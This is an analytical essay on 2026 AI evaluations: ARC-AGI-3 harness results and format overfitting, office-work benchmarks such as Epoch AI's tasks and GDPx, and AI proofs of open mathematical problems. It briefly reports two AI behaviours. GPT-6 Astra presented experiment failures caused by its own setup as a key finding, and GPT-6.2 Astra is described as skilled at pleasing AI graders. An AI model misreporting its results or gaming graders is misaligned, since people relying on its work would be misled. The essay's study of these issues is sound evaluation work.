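The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes this as success on a known game and failure on an unfamiliar one. But according to *ARC-AGI-3*, the hired researchers worked with three games, ls20, ft09 and vc33, and had no access to the full public set at the time. TR87 and BP35 were therefore apparently both new to the Duke team. If so, the harness worked on one new game but not on another. People also found BP35 much harder, completing it in 2 of 14 attempts, compared with 6 of 12 for TR87. The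 harness's benefit was uneven, but this example is weak evidence that it worked only on games its designers had seen.

The TR87 result shows that Opus 4.6 could play at least one game through the text format. The foundation also takes it as proof that the format didn't hold the models back, but the Duke harness let the model process the grids with code, so the result doesn't show that Opus could read them equally well without tools.

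Zeng, Wang and colleagues built a harness called Schema, which has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program's predictions against what has happened, and use the program to plan. They report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 together scored 99% on the public games and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95%. If a game's score was below 80, they reran the game with a stronger model or setting and kept the higher score. This selection inflates the totals, but it can't explain most of Sol's rise from its official score of 13%.

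These scores are evidence that 2026 models can play the games when software organizes their work, and that the low official scores understated what they could do with tools. They are poor evidence of what the models could do unaided with a new kind of task. Public-set scores call for particular caution because anyone can study those games. To show this, the foundation released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves.

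Systems prepared for the benchmark can do well on private games too. In a 2025 preview competition, the winning entry, a small neural network that learned which actions would change the screen, scored 12.6% on three hidden games. That was far above the language models' scores at launch, although the games were different. The winning entry in the 2026 competition scored 72.6%, according to Faisal. A high score on unseen games therefore doesn't by itself show that a system's ability extends beyond this kind of game.

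### Training on the format

Even when the games are private, a developer can train a model on similar ones. The foundation calls this "domain-specific overfitting" and believes it happened, deliberately or not, with the older puzzles. In a test on ARC-AGI-2, Gemini 3 Deep Think called color 3 green and color 6 magenta. Those are the benchmark's color codes, but the prompt mentioned neither the codes nor the benchmark. The model had evidently learned the format, though this doesn't show how much it helped. A developer could go further by generating millions of puzzles, checking the solutions automatically and training on the successful reasoning.

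Opus 5's jump to 30.2% raised the same question, because Anthropic developed the model after ARC-AGI-3 became public. The foundation attributed the jump to stronger logical reasoning. Opus 5 completed five public games that no model had beaten before, and it translated some games into algebra. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares the jump with the model's result on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 scored 43.4 on Witness, statistically tied with Kimi K3 and Fable 5, and improved much less over Opus 4.8 than on ARC-AGI-3.

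In one Witness game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move. In another that combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on data from the same genre, in which case the result would resemble transfer within a benchmark.

The Witness results support the narrower claim that Opus 5's progress on ARC-AGI-3 overstated its progress on interactive puzzles in general, but they can't show what Anthropic trained on. The timing is also weaker evidence than it looks, because three of the games had been public since July 2025 and developers of earlier models could have trained on the format too.

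Differences in scoring may explain part of the contrast. On ARC-AGI-3, a model that halves the number of actions it takes on a level can quadruple its score for that level, and later levels count for more. The same improvement in reasoning could therefore raise a model's score much more on ARC-AGI-3 than on Witness. This problem doesn't affect the lower score on the unusual game, because both models played it, but that result comes from only one game.

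A better test would use two sets of new games that first-time players find equally hard. One set would follow the ARC-AGI-3 format, and the other would have different screens, controls and kinds of rules. Suppose a model from before the format became public scores 30% on both sets, and a later model scores 80% on the first and 50% on the second. About 30 points of the 50-point gain on the first set would then be specific to the format. The games would have to be easy enough for the older model to score well above zero.

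### Separating the conditions

Some current models still do much worse on ARC-AGI-3 than on the static puzzles. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for example, scored 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2 and 5.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in October. An evaluator could look for the cause by changing one condition at a time. Stating the rules and the goal at the start would remove the need to discover them. Starting the model at a later level, with a correct summary of the earlier ones, would shorten the task. Letting it run code would show how much it loses without tools.

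For each version, the evaluator should report both the number of levels the model completes and its efficiency score. A model that knows the rules may need fewer actions on levels it could already complete, which would raise its efficiency score even if it completed no additional levels. People should play the same versions, because the human baseline includes actions spent discovering the rules.

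The leading models already score close to 100% with the adapter, so this experiment would require harder games to test them. Their results are strong evidence against the view that AI systems can succeed only when a test supplies the rules and the goal. But every game has a fixed goal and rules that always work the same way, and ARC Prize stresses that this doesn't represent the open-endedness of the real world.

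## Results on real work and unsolved mathematics

In November 2026, a mathematician and an AI model proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. The same month, Epoch AI reported that six recent models had attempted some of its everyday work and that none had done a single task to the standard it sets for employees. Neither result comes from an ordinary benchmark, and they suggest very different limits to the models' abilities.

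### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI took the tasks from jobs its staff do regularly. An October round had 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*, October 23). The models had to gather context and use tools, as an employee would. The score is the share of items on a staff rubric that the model's work met. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026).

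Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led that round with an average of 65%. Hong and colleagues warn that this score doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to automation, because the missing items may be the hard ones. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with a token limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A researcher who noticed the empty replies would have raised the limit and run the experiment again.

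The November round included newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports hand-graded averages of 65% for GPT-6.2 Astra and about 82% for Claude Fable 5.2, a gap of 17 points. The two models roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the index seems not to measure something that matters for this work.

The size of the gap is uncertain because there are so few tasks. Suppose the November round also had 11 tasks, and the difference between the two models had a standard deviation of 20 points across tasks. The standard error of the average difference would then be 20/√11, or about 6 points, and a gap of 17 points would be unlikely to arise by chance. With a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error would be about 9 points and the gap would not be statistically significant.

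No model met the staff standard on any task, partly because of how Epoch AI chose the tasks. It had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try. If Epoch AI keeps removing tasks once models can do them, the remaining ones will always look too hard for models. The standard is also set by Epoch AI's own staff, who know its style and readers, so a skilled outsider might fail some of the tasks too. On one task, analyzing a data center, two Claude models did reach the level Epoch AI expects of a contractor.

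### AA-Briefcase and GDPx

Two larger tests also try to reproduce office work. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* describes four projects, each set over several weeks, in fields such as data science, product management and corporate strategy. The agent works through the weeks in order, producing spreadsheets, presentations and memos for 91 tasks in all. It has to find the facts it needs in thousands of files, including emails, meeting transcripts and large data exports. The headline score combines the share of rubric checks passed with ratings of analytical and presentation quality, which come from comparing pairs of outputs.

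When the test came out in June 2026, Claude Fable 5 passed the largest share of checks but met every criterion on only about three of the 91 tasks (3%). No model scored above 50% on 31 of the tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. Weaker models often failed at basic execution, while stronger models made mistakes that were harder to notice.

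SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, released *GDPx* in November. Fourteen specialist companies supplied its 206 tasks, which span 11 fields. The agent usually has up to eight hours per task. In the finance example described in Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*, a fund is buying about 62% of a snack company for $880 million, and the agent has to find the relevant facts in some 2,000 files.

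Claude Opus 5.5 led at launch with 12.0%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 10.9% and GPT-6 Astra with 9.6%. Each field has equal weight, and nearly every model scored zero in both finance and law. If Opus 5.5 also scored zero in both, it averaged about 14.7% in the other nine fields. Its lead over Carbon is about two tasks.

By November 26, GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first on GDPx, although Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, call it bad at software engineering. Fable 5.2 was behind Astra on GDPx but well ahead of it on Epoch AI's tasks. Realistic tests of work evidently measure different abilities, so a buyer who relied on either ranking could easily choose the wrong model for a different job.

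### What the low scores leave open

The tests differ from an exam in several ways at once.

| | Epoch AI's tasks | AA-Briefcase | GDPx |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of tasks | 11 (October) | 91 | 206 |
| Information | The model gathers context | Thousands of files | A simulated workplace, with about 2,000 files in one finance task |
| Length | Varied staff tasks | Linked tasks over several simulated weeks | Up to eight hours per task |
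| Grading | Share of a staff rubric, by hand | Rubric and pairwise comparisons | Share of attempts that pass, with three attempts per task |
| Best result | About 82% of the rubric; no task to staff standard | Every criterion met on 3% of tasks (June) | 12.0% (early November) |

A failing score on the snack-company task doesn't show whether the model missed a file, lost track of the work after several hours, misused a spreadsheet tool or made one error that the grader treats as fatal. GDPval, the older OpenAI test that SemiAnalysis wants to replace, puts every necessary detail in the prompt. But comparing a model's scores on the two tests would not isolate the effect of having to search for information, because the tests also differ in length, tools and grading.

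An evaluator could first give the agent only the relevant files and change nothing else. If the agent then succeeded, finding those files was the problem. If it still failed, the evaluator could supply correct intermediate results, such as a finished table of the company's debts, to see whether the agent could do the last part of the job.

Some of the low scores come from safety filters instead. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI have filters that block certain requests, and a blocked request earns no points. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* reports that GPT-6 Astra moved from third place to first when SemiAnalysis left out cybersecurity, biology and alignment, the three fields where the filters sometimes intervene. Each model also ran in its own developer's harness where possible, so the GDPx rankings reflect both the model and the harness.

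The designers also wanted hard tasks. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) discuss how much expertise it takes to write finance or cybersecurity tasks that current models solve less than 20% of the time. Because the tasks were built to be that hard, a score of 12% is weak evidence of how much of a banker's ordinary week a model could handle.

### Strict and lenient grading

A model whose work is mostly right can still produce very few perfect results, because a strict pass rule turns small defects into failures. Small chances of error add up across criteria, as they do across the steps of a long task. A model with a 90% chance of meeting each of 30 independent criteria would meet all of them only about 4% of the time, close to Fable 5's result on AA-Briefcase. Real criteria are not independent, since one wrong figure early on can spoil several at once, so the true chance of meeting them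 all would usually be higher.

Artificial Analysis also runs an even stricter test, on legal documents. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* explains that the test requires a pass on every criterion and gives zero for any material hallucination. That rule is sensible for a contract that nobody will read again before signing, but it can give a nearly finished draft the same score as a useless one.

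The success rate on BankerToolBench, an April 2026 test of tasks that take junior investment bankers five hours on average, depends heavily on the threshold chosen. According to The Decoder's *500 investment bankers review AI outputs and find none ready*, bankers judged that none of the models' outputs could go to a client unchanged, 13% needed light edits, 19% needed moderate edits, 41% needed a major rework, and 27% were unusable. The success rate is therefore 0% if outputs must be ready to send, 13% if light edits are allowed, and 73% if any usable output counts.

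The strict figure is the relevant one for judging whether AI could replace a banker. To judge whether it saves a banker time, the evaluator would have to measure editing time, because reworking a bad financial model may take longer than building a new one.

### Why a new proof cannot be recalled

Unsolved mathematics is a much cleaner test of training overlap than competition problems are. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) notes that International Mathematical Olympiad problems have known answers, which may have been in a model's training data. If nobody has proved a conjecture, the training data can't contain a proof, even in paraphrase.

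A model may know thousands of published methods and find a new proof by applying one that nobody had tried on the problem. Mathematicians work this way too, and combining known methods into a new proof is a large part of what people mean by mathematical ability. A new proof rules out two forms of training overlap, exact recall and semantic duplicates of the proof, but the model may still have relied heavily on wider learning.

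The argument is weaker for obscure problems, because "open" sometimes only means that nobody has found the existing solution. The mathematician Thomas Bloom's website tracks the problems posed by Paul Erdős. In 2024 and the first eight months of 2025, 111 of them changed from open to solved, but Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that some had been solved years earlier. An AI system that appears to solve such a problem may only be retrieving a solution it memorized from a forgotten paper, though that is still useful.

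### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

No forgotten paper could explain the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which begins as the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

and extends to complex values of s where the sum itself has no finite value. Apart from some well-understood exceptions, every s at which the function equals zero has real part 1/2. The positions of these zeros control how regularly the prime numbers are spread.

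Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with Claude and released it on November 20, 2026. It was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after several independent checks. Rubinstein (2026) confirmed the original result and its extension to a wider family of functions in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. He also checked a 76,000-line version that appeared on November 25.

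The proof rules out some narrow explanations much more firmly than others. It rules out recall of the answer. It also rules out the idea that the model can succeed only at tasks with a few steps, because even the shorter version runs to tens of thousands of lines. Checking the proof by computer removes most of the doubt about grading, since the check doesn't rely on an answer key that could be wrong or a judge who could be swayed.

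It provides little evidence about static inputs or unfamiliar interfaces. The problem was fully stated from the start and did not change during the work. Mathematical text and computer code are also among the material most familiar to language models.

If a model made uncorrected errors independently at a rate of just one per million lines, its chance of writing 17 million lines without an error would be e^−17, or about 1 in 24 million. Claude must therefore have had something that caught its mistakes, almost certainly the Lean checker. The proof shows what a model can do with an excellent tool for finding errors, but few office workers have such a tool.

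### Human guidance

Alpöge guided the approach, at least for much of the way. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Choosing an approach can be the hardest part of a proof, because most approaches to a famous problem fail. If the decisive idea came from Alpöge, the proof is better evidence that Claude can carry out a plan than that it can find one.

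One way to test whether the human guidance was essential would be to give the same frozen version of Claude only the statement of the hypothesis, with no guidance or internet access. A later version wouldn't work, because its training data could include the published proof. If Claude succeeded, the guidance could not have been essential. A single failure would show little, because the original success may also have depended on luck.

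The human role varies from one result to another, and editing a finished argument is a much smaller contribution than choosing the approach. In mid-2026, OpenAI announced that an internal version of Astra had produced new results on ten mathematical problems. In a statement quoted in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the company credits the model with the solutions and says that humans then prepared the manuscripts with its help.

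### Solved problems and failed attempts

OpenAI chose which ten problems to announce after the model had solved them. Willison (2026) put the cost at less than $2,000 per problem and said that OpenAI had not disclosed how many other problems it had spent that much on without success. Understanding AI reports that the attempts included the Millennium Prize problems and estimates that the model solved at most 1–5% of the conjectures it tried. If each failure cost as much as a success, each solution would have cost about $40,000 to $200,000, including the failed attempts.

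A correct proof is correct no matter how many other attempts failed. Enough guesses will eventually produce a good score on a multiple-choice exam, but guessing won't produce a valid proof of a deep theorem. The failures do matter for claims about reliability, such as the claim that a mathematician who brings the model a new problem can expect an answer.

Lists compiled by other people give a fairer picture, because nobody can leave out the failures. In August, METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) used several such lists, including Hilbert's problems and Ben Green's 100 open problems, as a crude measure of progress. It concluded that mathematics was probably speeding up, but that the change was hard to quantify. By then, AI systems had solved 3 of the 50 open problems in Epoch AI's FrontierMath collection, and most of those 3 were among the less interesting. AI systems did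 better on First Proof, a set of ten problems that 30 mathematicians gathered at Harvard to grade. Johnson's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* reports that four AI systems between them received passing grades on seven of the ten, though any one system may have solved fewer.

In December, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), by the LessWrong author djbinder, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025, when the most in a single year was four. The earlier rate was under one a year, so the new rate is more than 60 times as high.

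Because the ranking depends on mentions in papers, AI companies could not choose which problems counted. Nor can the AI results be explained by a focus on finding counterexamples, which can be easier than proving a general statement. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade.

The count still doesn't show how much of the thinking people did in each case, or how many of the remaining 68 problems the models tried and failed to solve. If AI deserves most of the credit for the 32 solved problems, its success rate on the problems that someone seriously attempted is at least 32%.

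### Why the results might differ

The results on work and mathematics are compatible if current models are strong where answers can be checked and uneven elsewhere. No program can check a corporate strategy memo the way Lean checks a formal proof. Checking helps in training because a developer can have a model attempt huge numbers of problems and reward the attempts that pass. It also helps during a task because the model can detect a wrong step and try again, which keeps errors from accumulating.

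Epoch AI's results fit this account fairly well. In October the models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones. In November they relied on their first attempts at research tasks and had trouble picking out the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which leaves them without a good way to improve their own reports.

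Other users have formed similar impressions. Mowshowitz writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. He adds that it is very good at producing what an AI grader will like, which is a reason to trust hand grading more for this model. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* is a partial counterexample. Its author gave Fable 5.2 an open-ended request for something impressive, and it made a video that he considered the work of a human expert. No program could have checked the result, but one admired video is much weaker evidence than a set of graded tasks.

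GDPx fits the explanation poorly, because GPT-6.2 Astra led overall but did badly on the software tasks, and software is among the easiest kinds of work to check. Perhaps it matters who can do the checking. A Lean user can run the checker at any time, whereas a coding agent may have to satisfy hidden tests for requirements it has misunderstood. But we should be a little suspicious of this adjustment, because with enough adjustments the explanation could fit any result.

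Another, simpler explanation for part of the contrast is that news about mathematics reports the successes, while tests of office work report the average over every task. A model that solves 3% of the open problems it attempts and does 3% of office tasks perfectly has the same success rate in both, but the first result makes headlines and the second looks like a failure. The results are uneven only in comparison with people, since almost no mathematician ever solves a famous open problem, while a competent employee does acceptable work most weeks.

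Two experiments could count against the explanation based on checking. In the first, agents would do office tasks with a reliable checker that lists which requirements their draft has not met, but not how to meet them. If their scores barely rose, the lack of a checker was not what held them back. Control agents would receive an equally long list of general advice instead, since any extra feedback might help a little.

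The second experiment would ask models for mathematical work that no program can check, such as proposing a research question worth a year of someone's time or explaining why a proof works. Mathematicians would compare the models' work with that of human colleagues without knowing which was which. If the models did as well on these tasks as they do on proofs, the dividing line would have to be elsewhere, perhaps between problems fully stated at the start and jobs where the worker has to find out what is needed.
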